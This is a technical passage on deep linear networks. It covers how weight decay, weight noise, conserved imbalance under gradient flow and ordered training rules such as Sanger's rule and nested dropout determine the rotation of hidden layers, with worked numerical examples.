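Lindsey and Menon prove this for square layers and a product of full rank. Among all the equivalent weights, the ones with the smallest sum of squares are exactly the balanced ones. Their proof uses a theorem from algebraic geometry, but for two layers a short calculation is enough. Start from balanced weights and call the shared matrix B = W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Mixing by M changes the sum of squares to

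Σ (pᵢ + 1/pᵢ) eᵢᵀBeᵢ,

where the pᵢ are the eigenvalues of MᵀM and the eᵢ are its eigenvectors. Since p + 1/p is at least 2 and B has only positive eigenvalues, the total is smallest when every pᵢ is 1, which makes M a rotation. In a deeper network, if two adjacent layers are not balanced, we can rebalance them without changing their product or the other layers, and this lowers the sum. At the minimum, then, all adjacent layers must be balanced.

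Balanced layers all have the same singular values, the N-th roots of the strengths of the product. Suppose the product of a three-layer network has strengths 8 and 1. If one layer equals the product and the other two are the identity, the squared weights add up to 65 + 2 + 2 = 69. If the layers are balanced, each has singular values 2 and 1, and the total is 3 × 5 = 15.

Each hidden layer keeps its own rotation, which limits what we can read from a single layer. With W = UΣVᵀ and Λ the matrix of cube roots, the balanced three-layer weights are

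W₁ = R₁ΛVᵀ, W₂ = R₂ΛR₁ᵀ and W₃ = UΛR₂ᵀ.

The SVD of the first layer gives the input directions of the learned components, and the SVD of the last layer gives their output directions. The SVD of the middle layer gives only their strengths, because arbitrary rotations determine its directions on both sides.

The theorem covers only products of full rank. Kamber and Parhi cite a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that all minimisers of the penalised problem are balanced, whatever their rank, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.

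Lindsey and Menon also calculate how fast the penalty removes an imbalance. If we move along the equivalent weights in the direction that reduces the sum of squares fastest, each difference WₖWₖᵀ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ shrinks exponentially at the same rate, and there is no unbalanced minimum where the process could stop. In ordinary training, the rate is proportional to the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.005, the imbalance halves about every 3,500 steps. A network can fit its data in far fewer steps, so weak weight decay and a short training run may leave much of the original mixing in place.

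This calculation assumes that training follows the exact gradient. According to *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), gradient descent with weight decay always ends at weights with balanced norms in a two-layer linear network, but the noise in stochastic gradient descent leads to a different balance. Some training processes produce balanced weights without any penalty, as the next section explains.

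### The smallest weights for a given task

Weight decay with a very small λ selects, from all the weights that minimise the error, those with the smallest sum of squares. Braun and colleagues derived these minimum-norm weights for two layers without a bottleneck:

W₁ = R√D Vᵀ and W₂ = U√D Rᵀ,

where UDVᵀ is the SVD of the least-squares solution and R has perpendicular columns of length 1. Compared with their formula for all optimal weights, R has replaced the arbitrary matrix Q, and all the other terms have gone. The hidden layer no longer responds to irrelevant or unobserved inputs, so the output layer has no interference to cancel.

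Weight decay can greatly reduce the sum of squared weights. In the earlier example of a network that should output x₁, the hidden units computed x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, x₂ and 4x₃, and the output weights were 1, −1 and 5. The squares of the weights in both layers add up to 50. The smallest possible total is 2, which a network reaches by copying x₁ into one hidden unit and from there to the output, or by using a rotated version of this.

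The second task-specific family minimises the squared hidden responses plus the squared decoder weights. It also ignores irrelevant inputs, but its encoder weights from unobserved inputs can take any value because they never produce a response. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, small responses require small encoder weights, and the two families coincide up to scale. Otherwise, they split the network's input-output map between the layers differently. Noise in the weights favours the second family.

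### Noise in the weights

Suppose the weights of a network fluctuate slightly every time it runs, as the strengths of connections in a brain do. Let a network with one hidden unit copy the number 1, with weight a going in and weight b coming out. Add independent noise ε₁ and ε₂ to the two weights, each with mean zero and variance s². The output becomes

(b + ε₂)(a + ε₁) = ab + bε₁ + aε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

When we average the squared error over the noise, the products of different noise terms cancel, which leaves

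(1 − ab)² + s²(a² + b²) + s⁴.

The middle term is exactly weight decay with λ = s², because each layer multiplies the noise in the other. With weights of 10 and 0.1, noise in the smaller weight is ten times larger when it reaches the output, which far outweighs the reduction in noise from the larger weight.

For matrices, noise in the encoder passes through the decoder, so its effect grows with ‖W₂‖². Noise in the decoder multiplies the hidden responses, so its effect grows with their size. If m is the number of outputs, the noise adds

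s²(T‖W₂‖² + mH)

to the average squared error, plus a constant. T is the average squared length of the inputs, and H is the average squared length of the hidden responses. Braun and colleagues proved that the weights least sensitive to this noise are exactly those in their second family, once they scale the noise in the two layers appropriately.

In the running example, T is 14 and m is 3. The plain solution has ‖W₂‖² = 2 and H = 13, so the noise adds 67s². The mixed solution has ‖W₂‖² = 7 and H = 38, so the noise adds 212s². The two networks are equivalent without noise, but noise of standard deviation 0.1 raises the average error from 1 to about 1.68 in the plain network and to about 3.13 in the mixed one.

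Another solution does slightly better than the plain one here. Braun and colleagues exclude bottlenecks, but we can do the calculation directly for our autoencoder if the noise is too weak to change the product. For a component of variance v, let the decoder have strength b and the encoder 1/b. The noise then adds s²(14b² + 3v/b²), which is smallest when b⁴ = 3v/14. The two decoder strengths are therefore 1.18 and 0.96, and the total falls from 67s² to 65s². The decoder's SVD now gives the components in the right order, although the product matrix is still diag(1, 1, 0) and its SVD can't separate them. Minimum-norm weights for the same product would have equal strengths in the decoder. The strengths differ here because the noise penalises hidden responses, whose size depends on the variances in the data.

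Robustness to weight noise is closely related to flatness. If small random changes to the weights hardly raise the error, the error curves only gently around those weights. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (2022) studies the flattest solutions of two-layer matrix problems, measuring flatness by a scaled sum of the curvatures. The flattest solutions have nearly the smallest possible norm and are almost balanced, but they are not the same as the minimum-norm solutions.

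Lindsey and Menon arrive at rotations in another way. They draw all the weights from a normal distribution centred on zero and keep only the draws that give a particular product matrix. As the distribution narrows, the remaining weights concentrate on the balanced ones and spread evenly over all the rotations. Knowing only the product and this distribution therefore gives no reason to expect one rotation rather than another.

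### Noisy inputs and new data do not help

Braun and colleagues tested two useful properties of a network, robustness to noisy inputs and low error on new data, and found that neither favours readable hidden layers.

As with the denoising autoencoder, noise in the inputs only adds a penalty on the product matrix, so the hidden layer can still be mixed arbitrarily. The penalty favours functions that ignore unobserved inputs, since any response to them would pass noise to the output, but many different hidden-layer weights can produce such functions.

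Errors on new data also depend only on the product. The network in the example above outputs x₁ + 22x₃, which is wrong on new data where x₃ varies. Changing the last output weight from 5 to −0.5 makes the output exactly x₁ for every input. The network now generalises perfectly, but its hidden layer is unchanged and no easier to interpret.

Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to noisy weights might explain why different networks and brains often arrive at similar hidden responses. But they describe it as an inductive bias, a preference that some systems have, and not as a general principle. For any particular network, someone would have to show that training favoured small or robust weights, and good test results are not evidence of that.

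### The same tests on ReLU networks

Braun and colleagues repeated the noise tests on nonlinear networks. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights and using eight random initialisations. The hidden units were rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative sums with zero. A ReLU network does not allow arbitrary mixing, but there are other ways to change its weights without changing its function. They used four:

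- Scaling: they multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divided its outgoing weights by the same number.
- Nuisance units: they added units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- Duplication: they copied each unit and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
- Unobserved inputs: they changed the incoming weights only along input directions that never occur in the training data.

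Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Noise in the inputs harmed only the networks with altered weights for unobserved inputs, because the noise produced activity along those directions. Noise in the weights did no extra harm to these networks, but it made the test error of the other three kinds of altered network rise faster than that of the original networks.

The formula for linear networks helps explain the differences. A nuisance unit has no effect while its outgoing weights are exactly zero, but noise in those weights lets its random responses reach the output. Duplicated units were more robust than the other two kinds. If we duplicate the hidden unit of the small network with a = b = 1, independent noise in the two incoming weights partly averages out, and its contribution falls from s² to s²/2. Noise in the two outgoing weights contributes 2s² instead of s², so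 the total rises only from 2s² to 2.5s².

The tests show that noisy weights penalise the same kinds of unnecessary structure in a ReLU network as in a linear one. The tests only altered networks that were already trained, so they don't show that training with noise would remove such structure.

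## Which of the equivalent solutions gradient descent reaches

Weight decay and noise in the weights favour some equivalent weights over others, but the error alone is the same for all of them. Gradient descent on the error still ends at one particular set, and if its steps are very small, we can work out a good deal about that set from the starting weights.

### A difference that training conserves

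As the steps of gradient descent shrink, training approaches a continuous motion called gradient flow. Let the loss be any differentiable function of the product W = W₂W₁, and let G be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the entries of W. By the chain rule, the weights change at the rates

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ.

If we multiply the first rate on the right by W₁ᵀ and the second on the left by W₂ᵀ, both give −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ. So (dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ equals W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt). Adding each side to its own transpose gives the rate of change of W₁W₁ᵀ on the left and of W₂ᵀW₂ on the right. These two matrices therefore always change by the same amount, and their difference

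C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

keeps its starting value. We can call C the imbalance, since it is zero for balanced weights.

The argument works for any G, so it doesn't depend on the loss or the data. Menon credits the general theorem to Arora, Cohen and Hazan. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives a two-line proof for every pair of adjacent layers in a deeper network.

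With one weight per layer, the imbalance C is w₁² − w₂². If we train such a network to copy its input, the solutions lie on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. At (0.1, 0.1) the imbalance is 0, so training from there ends at (1, 1), the only solution with positive weights and no imbalance. At (2, 0.1) the imbalance is 4 − 0.01 = 3.99, and training from there ends near (2.06, 0.49), where the imbalance is still 3.99.

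Moving along a set of equivalent weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to that set. Gradient flow therefore moves the weights from one set to the next in the direction of steepest descent, never along a set.

### Small starts end close to a rotation

The starts (0.2, 0.1) and (2, 1) have the same proportions but lead to quite different solutions. The first has an imbalance of 0.03 and ends at about (1.008, 0.993), while the second has an imbalance of 3 and ends at about (1.82, 0.55). Training from small weights adds nearly all of the final weight, in roughly equal amounts to each layer, so the initial difference hardly matters. Large initial weights can also be balanced, as in the start (3, 3), which ends at (1, 1).

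For the three-two-three autoencoder, the imbalance determines how much the mixing matrix stretches. At a solution W₁ = MUᵀ and W₂ = UM⁻¹, we have W₁W₁ᵀ = MMᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ = (MMᵀ)⁻¹. Writing K for MMᵀ gives

C = K − K⁻¹.

K and C have the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue k of K satisfies k − 1/k = c for the matching eigenvalue c of C. This equation has only one positive solution, so C determines K, and K determines M up to a rotation applied before the stretch.

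If no starting weight exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, each layer's six squared weights add up to at most 0.06, so the eigenvalues of C lie between −0.06 and 0.06. The final M can then stretch or shrink any direction by at most about 1.5%. Our mixed solution, with hidden units x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, has an imbalance matrix with rows (−3, −6) and (−6, 3), so gradient flow can't reach it from such small weights. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) uses conserved quantities as coordinates on the set of minima and finds that common ways of choosing the starting weights lead to only a small part of that set.

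Small initial weights thus remove most of the arbitrary mixing without a penalty, but they don't make the autoencoder's decoder interpretable. Its singular values are all within about 1.5% of 1, so any differences between them come from the leftover imbalance, and the directions in its SVD depend on the arbitrary choice of initial weights.

When the imbalance is large, the imbalance matrix C leaves more than a rotation of the hidden layer undetermined. If we exchange the roles of x₁ and x₂ in the mixed solution, the hidden units compute −x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. C stays the same, but the inner product between the hidden responses to the corners (3, 2, 1) and (3, −2, 1) changes from −2 to 37. So even the hidden similarity matrix depends on details of the initialization that are not in C.

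### What balance does in a deep network

We have seen that balanced layers all have the same singular values. The output directions of each layer are also the input directions of the next. If layer k has the singular value decomposition Wₖ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, then WₖWₖᵀ = UₖΣₖ²Uₖᵀ and Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ = Vₖ₊₁Σₖ₊₁²Vₖ₊₁ᵀ. Balance means these two matrices are equal, so they have the same eigenvectors.

Each learned component then passes through the network along its own path. In the earlier balanced network with three layers and strengths 8 and 1, each layer doubles the first component and outputs it in the direction that the next layer doubles. The second component keeps its original size and travels in directions perpendicular to the first. In an unbalanced network, a layer can mix the two components, and a later layer has to separate them.

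If the layers are balanced at the start, this holds throughout training, because gradient flow keeps every imbalance at zero.

### How weight decay erases the imbalance

Weight decay adds −2λW₁ and −2λW₂ to the two rates of change. When we repeat the calculation, the terms with G still cancel, and what is left is

dC/dt = −4λC.

The imbalance therefore shrinks as e^(−4λt), whatever the loss.

In the last section, we moved through the equivalent weights in the direction that reduces the sum of squares fastest, which Lindsey and Menon call a balancing flow. For half the sum of squares, they prove that every imbalance matrix at time t equals its starting value times e^(−2t), for any depth and any full-rank product.

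The gradient of half the sum of the squared weights is the vector of weights itself, so without the restriction the flow would shrink all the weights as e^(−t), and C, which is quadratic in them, as e^(−2t). This motion has a part along the equivalent weights and a part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular part can't change C, by the conservation law, so the part along the equivalent weights accounts for the whole change.

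The balancing flow starts at (2.06, 0.49) and reaches about (1.14, 0.88) at time 1 and (1.002, 0.998) at time 3. The network's output equals its input throughout.

### More symmetries than conserved quantities

C is symmetric, so for d hidden units it contains only d(d + 1)/2 independent conserved numbers, fewer than the d² independent ways to mix the hidden layer. In physics, by contrast, Noether's theorem gives one conserved quantity for each independent continuous symmetry, such as angular momentum for rotations.

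Nguyen and Montúfar explain the shortfall. Of the four free directions they list for a two-layer network of width 2, only the three stretches have matching conserved quantities. In their framework, a symmetry has a matching conserved quantity only if its direction of motion is the gradient of some function. The stretches meet this condition, but the rotation doesn't. Turning the hidden layer through a full circle brings the weights back to where they started. If this motion followed the gradient of a function, the function would increase all the way around and couldn't return to its starting value. In a 2022 paper, Zhao and colleagues also found no conserved quantity for rotations with their method.

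For N square layers of width d and a product of full rank, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that there are at most (N − 1)d² independent conserved quantities. With three layers of width 100, this bound equals the 20,000 free directions we counted earlier, while the imbalance matrices give only 10,100 conserved quantities. The difference, 9,900, is the number of independent rotations. The bound therefore leaves room for further conserved quantities in deep networks. Nguyen and Montúfar's method for proving that a list is complete can't rule them out, because it requires the product to determine its factors, which it doesn't in these networks.

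When symmetries outnumber conserved quantities, the initial values of those quantities can't determine which minimum training will reach. They can still determine some of its properties. In a two-layer example, Nguyen and Montúfar show that the conserved quantities determine the singular values of the learned weight matrices.

### Learning one component at a time

Conservation also makes the speed of learning easy to calculate. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the starting layers already line up with the learned components. The components then evolve separately, each with one weight a into the hidden layer and one weight b out of it. The current strength of a component is u = ab, its final strength is s, and the rates given in the introduction imply

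du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u).

A component with conserved imbalance c = a² − b² has a² + b² = √(c² + 4u²), so the speed depends only on u, s and c.

For balanced weights, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − u). Saxe and colleagues solved it and found that the time needed to go from strength u₀ to strength u is

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u))],

where one unit of time is 1/η steps for a learning rate η. Suppose the target has strengths 3 and 1, like the example matrix from the introduction to the SVD, and both components start at 0.001. The stronger one reaches half its final strength at t = 1.33 and the weaker one at t = 3.45. When the stronger component is 90% learned, the weaker one has reached only 3%.

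These formulas assume that the weights start aligned, but in simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks that started from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. By their account, such networks are pushed towards separate components because the incoming and outgoing weights of one component make each other grow and point the same way in the hidden layer, while the weights of different components push each other apart until they are perpendicular.

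With N layers, the equation for equal weights becomes du/dt = Nu^(2−2/N)(s − u). If s = 1 and u starts at 0.001 in both networks, u initially grows at a rate of about 0.002 with two layers and about 0.0003 with three, so the deeper network has a longer initial plateau.

None of this depends on how the components are rotated in the hidden layer. Someone who saves the product matrix at regular intervals during training can see the components appear in order of strength, even if every hidden unit mixes all of them.

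This history is especially informative for a linear autoencoder without a penalty, because the final function does not separate the components. In the running example, the strength u of a component with variance v follows du/dt = 2vu(1 − u) if the loss is half the average squared error. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the first component reaches one half at t = 0.38 and the second at t = 0.86. The second takes 9/4 times as long, which is the ratio of the variances. At t = 0.6 the product matrix is roughly diag(0.98, 0.11, 0), and its SVD gives both axes in the right order. By the end of training the matrix is diag(1, 1, 0), which no longer shows the order.

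Gradient noise does not seem to change the order in which the network learns components. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) models stochastic gradient descent on balanced, aligned weights and finds that the network still learns the strongest components first and the weakest last, and that noise mainly changes how long each transition takes.

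### Unbalanced starts hide the stages

If the imbalance c is large, √(c² + 4u²) is close to |c|, and the equation becomes approximately du/dt = |c|(s − u). Every component then approaches its final strength at the same proportional rate, as in a one-layer network, so learning does not proceed in stages.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives a solution for the full range between these extremes in two-layer networks without a bottleneck. It holds when the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the imbalance is the same in every hidden direction, so that C = cI. Small random weights approximately satisfy the condition on C because they have almost no imbalance, and wide networks with a standard random initialisation also approximately satisfy it. The two extremes are commonly called rich learning, in which the hidden representation adapts to the task, and lazy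 learning, in which it hardly changes.

The imbalance also determines how the layers share each component. Dominé and colleagues show that a component of strength s has singular values

√(√(s² + c²/4) + c/2) in the encoder and √(√(s² + c²/4) − c/2) in the decoder.

For the earlier target with strengths 3 and 1, both layers have singular values 1.73 and 1 when c = 0. When c = 10, the encoder has 3.29 and 3.18, and the decoder has 0.91 and 0.31. The encoder then scales both components almost equally, so the hidden similarity matrix mostly reflects the inputs and contains little information about the task. The decoder's singular values are small but still show which component is stronger. A large negative c reverses the roles of the encoder and decoder.

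Dominé and colleagues confirmed this on a hierarchy of living things like the one in the elephant experiment. With c = 0, the similarity matrices of both layers showed the hierarchy after training. With a large imbalance, only the layer that started small showed it, and when both layers started with large random weights, neither did. To interpret one layer of a trained linear network, we therefore need to know how large its starting weights were relative to the other layer's.

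### Finite steps break the conservation law

Real training takes steps of finite size, and these change the imbalance slightly. For one weight per layer, let δ be the difference between the target and the output. One step of gradient descent adds ηw₂δ to w₁ and ηw₁δ to w₂. Squaring and subtracting shows that the step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly

1 − η²δ².

With η = 0.1, training from (2, 0.1) reduces the imbalance by about 1% and ends near (2.05, 0.49), almost where gradient flow would end. With η = 0.6, the output overshoots the target, δ stays large for several steps, and training ends near (1.08, 0.93).

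Large steps also make some solutions unstable. The curvature of the error at a point on the hyperbola is w₁² + w₂², and gradient descent can settle there only if the curvature is less than 2/η. With η = 0.6 the limit is 3.33, so training can't settle anywhere less balanced than about (1.73, 0.58). *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) finds that continued oscillations move the weights towards flatter, more balanced solutions.

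Balancing stops once the error reaches zero, because δ is then zero. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) notes that gradient descent with a learning rate below the stability limit may therefore converge to an unbalanced solution. Noisy targets prevent this by keeping δ away from zero. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and η is 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 7,000 steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that the correction makes little practical difference for networks that start with small or balanced weights, since they have almost no imbalance to remove.

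Finite steps don't always balance the layers. For matrices, one step changes C by η² times the difference between two squared gradients, one for each layer, and this difference can have either sign. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* shows that stochastic gradient descent pushes autoencoders with a narrow hidden layer away from balance. At a solution of the running example, every training example pushes the decoder slightly out of the correct plane, but none changes the encoder, because the decoder's output has no component in the direction of the error. The decoder therefore gradually grows while the encoder shrinks.

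The decoder's singular values grow faster for components with larger variance, so its SVD can briefly separate the components. With one example per step, η = 0.01 and a balanced start, the paper's formula gives singular values of about 1.68 and 1.39 after 5,000 steps, so the SVD would return the two axes in the right order. But growth also increases the curvature, and growth stops near the limit of stability. The paper predicts that all the singular values end up at the same level, about 4.7 in this example, and the SVD then no longer separates the components.

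*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast different training methods remove the influence of the initial weights. Over K steps with batches of b examples, the effect of gradient noise grows with η²K/b and that of weight decay with ληK. The effect of adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, grows with ηK. Since η is usually small, gradient noise is by far the slowest of the three.

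They tested this on an image classifier with nonlinear units, varying the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, stochastic gradient descent fitted at least 99.5% of the training images from every start, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely reduced this spread, while a higher learning rate with strong weight decay cut it to 0.3 percentage points. The spread with Adam was 4.3 points. The methods rank in the same order as in the linear calculation, although the experiment doesn't compare equivalent weights, because these networks learned different functions.

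Losing the influence of the starting point does not necessarily make the weights balanced. A simplified version of Adam that changes every weight by the same amount per step would conserve w₁ − w₂ instead of w₁² − w₂². From (2, 0.1), it would end near (2.33, 0.43), which is less balanced than where gradient flow ends.

### The rotation comes from the random start

Suppose we train a linear network twice, starting the second run from the first run's initial weights with the hidden layer rotated by R, so that W₁ becomes RW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Rᵀ. The gradients rotate in the same way, so the second run is an exact rotated copy of the first at every step. This holds for finite steps, with weight decay, and for stochastic gradient descent if both runs see the examples in the same order. With Baldi and Hornik's alternating procedure, the same is true for any invertible mixing of the hidden units,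 not only rotations.

If the starting weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution with mean zero, every rotation of those weights is an equally likely starting point. Gradient descent commutes with these rotations, so every rotation of the solution is equally likely too, and training does not favour putting a component into a single unit. This argument does not hold for Adam, because it rescales each weight's update separately, which does not commute with rotation.

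When the starting weights are small, we can trace the rotation back to them. The first layer maps a component's input direction to a hidden vector a, and the second layer reads the component's output direction from a hidden vector b. While all the weights are small, the equations of Saxe and colleagues reduce to da/dt = sb and db/dt = sa, where s is the component's strength, so the sum a + b grows exponentially and the difference a − b shrinks. The strongest component therefore ends up along the initial direction of its a + b in the hidden layer.

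In two runs on the target with strengths 3 and 1, a + b for the first component might be (0.03, 0.01) and (−0.02, 0.02). The component then settles along (0.95, 0.32) in the first run and (−0.71, 0.71) in the second. With one choice of sign for the second component, the first hidden unit has input weights (1.24, 1.13) in the first network and (−1.30, −0.56) in the second. Both networks compute the same function, have the same hidden similarity matrix and learned their components at the same times, but their hidden units don't match.

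Gradient noise doesn't remove the disagreement either. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem is about whole layers, not single units. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) has a similar theorem about whole layers, which holds even if each network's inputs are multiplied by a different invertible matrix.

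## Training rules that recover each component separately

Weight decay, small starting weights and gradient noise all leave the hidden layer free to rotate because they affect all hidden units in the same way. Training has to treat the units differently to give each one its own component. Researchers have found several ways to do this, some as old as Baldi and Hornik's theorem.

### Oja's rule and Sanger's extension

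In 1982, Erkki Oja proposed a rule for training a single linear unit with weights w and output h = w·x. After each input x, the weights change by

ηh(x − hw),

where η is the learning rate. The first part, ηhx, changes each weight in proportion to the product of its input and the unit's output, which is known as Hebbian learning. On its own, it would make the weights grow without limit. The second part, −ηh²w, shrinks them and brings their length to 1.

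In the running example, let the weights be (a, b, c) and let v be the variance of the output. On average, the weights change at the rates (9 − v)a, (4 − v)b and (1 − v)c. Whatever v is, the ratio b/a shrinks as e^(−5t) and c/a as e^(−8t). Unless a starts at exactly zero, the weights converge to (1, 0, 0) or (−1, 0, 0), the first principal component.

Several units trained this way would all learn the first component. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, therefore changed the rule for unit i to

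ηhᵢ(x − h₁w₁ − … − hᵢwᵢ).

For the first unit, this is Oja's rule. The second unit also subtracts the first unit's contribution from the input. Once the first unit has learned the first axis, the second effectively applies Oja's rule to (0, x₂, x₃), which varies most along the second axis. All the units learn at the same time. Sanger proved that, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, their weights converge from random initial values to the leading components in order, with probability 1.

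If every unit subtracted the contributions of all the units, the rule would be the ordinary gradient step for the decoder of an autoencoder whose encoder is the decoder's transpose. Because that rule is the same for every unit, it determines only the space the units span, not the rotation within it. Having unit i subtract only the contributions of units 1 through i determines the rotation as well.

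Sanger used the rule with eight units to compress a photograph in patches of 8 by 8 pixels, as Cottrell and colleagues had done. Because the variances fell from one unit to the next, Sanger could store the first two outputs with five bits each, the third with three and the other five with two each. Each patch therefore took 23 bits, or 0.36 bits per pixel, with an average squared error of 4.3% of the average squared brightness. Hidden units with equal variances don't allow this saving, because each needs the same number of bits.

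In Sanger's rule, any error in an early unit changes the input to later units, so Sanger recommends standard matrix methods when more than the first few components must be accurate.

### Training with some of the units removed

Another way to order the hidden units is to train the early ones to work without the later ones. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) draw a random number b at each training step, set every hidden unit after the b-th to zero, and train the network to reconstruct the input from the rest. The first unit is always kept, and the last is kept only when b equals the number of units.

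For the three-two-three autoencoder, suppose that b is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Rotating the plain solution by an angle θ doesn't change the error when both units are present, which is 1. With only the first unit, the network keeps a variance of 9cos²θ + 4sin²θ, so its error is 5 + 5sin²θ. The average of the two errors is

3 + 2.5 sin²θ,

which is lowest when the first unit represents the first component. At 45 degrees the average is 4.25, and when the units have swapped components it is 5.5.

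The same argument works for any number of units. The principal components, in order, minimise the error for every b at once, so any solution that minimises the average must minimise each error. The first unit must keep the first component, the first two units the first two components, and so on. The size of each unit's weights remains free, as on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Rippel and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the decoder's columns to be perpendicular and have length 1.

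Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, replace the random choice with a sum of the errors from using the first unit, the first two units and so on up to all of them. For our autoencoder, this loss is twice the average above. They show that the decoder's columns converge to the ordered principal components, again with arbitrary lengths. Bao and colleagues analyse a version in which each error can have its own weight, and point out that Oftadeh and colleagues' loss is the case with equal weights.

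Both methods have trouble with the later units. Rippel and colleagues choose b so that larger values are increasingly rare. In one of their networks with 100 hidden units, the last unit was present in only about 0.003% of the draws, so it received very little training. They therefore freeze each early unit once it has converged and continue training the rest. Adding up all the errors avoids the random draws, but Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *PCAE* that this takes more computation as the number of hidden units grows, and that the largest errors, which come from using few units, dominate the sum.

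### Unequal weight decay

Ordinary weight decay penalises all hidden units equally. Bao and colleagues instead give unit i its own penalty λᵢ, which applies to the weights going into it and coming out of it, with λ₁ < λ₂ and so on. The encoder is still the transpose of the decoder at every critical point. At the minimum, decoder column i is the i-th principal component multiplied by

√(1 − λᵢ/vᵢ),

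where vᵢ is the component's variance. Only the sign of each column remains free. The theorem requires the variances to be different and the largest penalty to be smaller than the variance of every component the network should keep. Under these conditions, Bao and colleagues prove that there are no bad local minima.

With penalties of 1 and 2 in the running example, the decoder's columns are ±0.943 times the first axis and ±0.707 times the second. Their squared lengths are 8/9 and 1/2. If we rotate the hidden layer by θ, the error stays the same but the penalty rises by

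2(2 − 1)(8/9 − 1/2) sin²θ = 0.78 sin²θ.

The penalty is lowest when the unit with the smaller penalty has the longer column, which is the column for the component with more variance.

A variational autoencoder can produce a similar effect without hand-chosen unequal penalties. It adds random noise to its hidden responses, and its training objective keeps their distribution close to a standard normal. According to *Principal Bit Analysis* (2021), the linear version has the same optimum as probabilistic PCA, which leaves a rotation undetermined. But if the noise is independent in each hidden unit, the network learns separate components. The ideal noise is independent only when the decoder's columns are perpendicular, so a rotation that mixes components of different strengths would require correlated noise, which the network can't produce.

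Bao and colleagues show that, once the encoder and the noise are optimal for the decoder, the decoder's gradient contains a term that is exactly an unequal weight decay. The penalty on each unit is proportional to 1/(‖w‖² + σ²), where w is the unit's decoder column and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. In the running example with σ² = 1, the squared column lengths are 8 and 3, so the penalties are in the ratio 1/9 to 1/4. Because the penalties depend on the weights, the components are separated but in no fixed order, and either unit can end up with the first one.

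### Why the rotation takes so long to learn

Training with unequal weight decay leads to the right solution, but it can take a very long time. It first finds the right plane quickly, because leaving that plane raises the error steeply. It then has to rotate the hidden layer within the plane, which can be slow because the rotation barely changes the loss.

The condition number is the largest curvature of the loss at the minimum divided by the smallest. The largest curvature limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how fast the weights move along the flattest direction, so the number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the condition number.

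With penalties of 1 and 2, the loss curves about 57 times as strongly when we stretch the first component as when we rotate the hidden layer. Those penalties raise the average squared error from 1 to 2.11. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 raise it only to 1.01, but they increase the ratio of the two curvatures to about 8,900. The difference between the penalties and the resulting difference between the column lengths both become ten times smaller, so the loss curves about a hundred times less when we rotate the hidden layer.

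Better penalties can't solve the problem completely. Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the condition number that holds even for the best possible choice. For k hidden units and leading variances v₁ to vₖ, it is

2(k − 1)(v₁ − vₖ)[(v₂ − vₖ) + … + (vₖ₋₁ − vₖ)]/(v₁vₖ).

For the version of nested dropout that averages over b, the corresponding bound, with the best possible probabilities, is

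8v₁(k − 1)²/(v₁ − vₖ).

For three hidden units and variances of 9, 4 and 1, the lower bounds on the condition numbers are 96/9 (about 10.7) for the penalties and 36 for nested dropout. We can't conclude that nested dropout is slower, because the true condition numbers may be much higher. In practice, nobody knows the variances in advance, so the chosen penalties and dropout probabilities will usually be worse than the best ones.

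The second bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of units. Training distinguishes neighbouring units i and i + 1 only when b = i, since any other value of b keeps both or drops both. With more units, training must divide the probability among more values of b and separate more components within the same range of variances. With 20 hidden units, the bound is at least 2,888 whatever the variances are.

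### Adding the rotation directly

Gradient descent on the error alone never moves along the set of equivalent weights, and adding a small penalty pushes it only weakly in that direction. Bao and colleagues add this movement directly to the update and call the result the rotation-augmented gradient.

For two hidden units with covariance c, each step combines an ordinary gradient step on the error with a small rotation. The rotation adds ηc/2 times the second unit's encoder weights to the first unit's and subtracts ηc/2 times the first unit's from the second's. The decoder's columns change in the same way. In the limit of small steps, these changes cancel in the product of the two layers, so the rotation does not affect the error.

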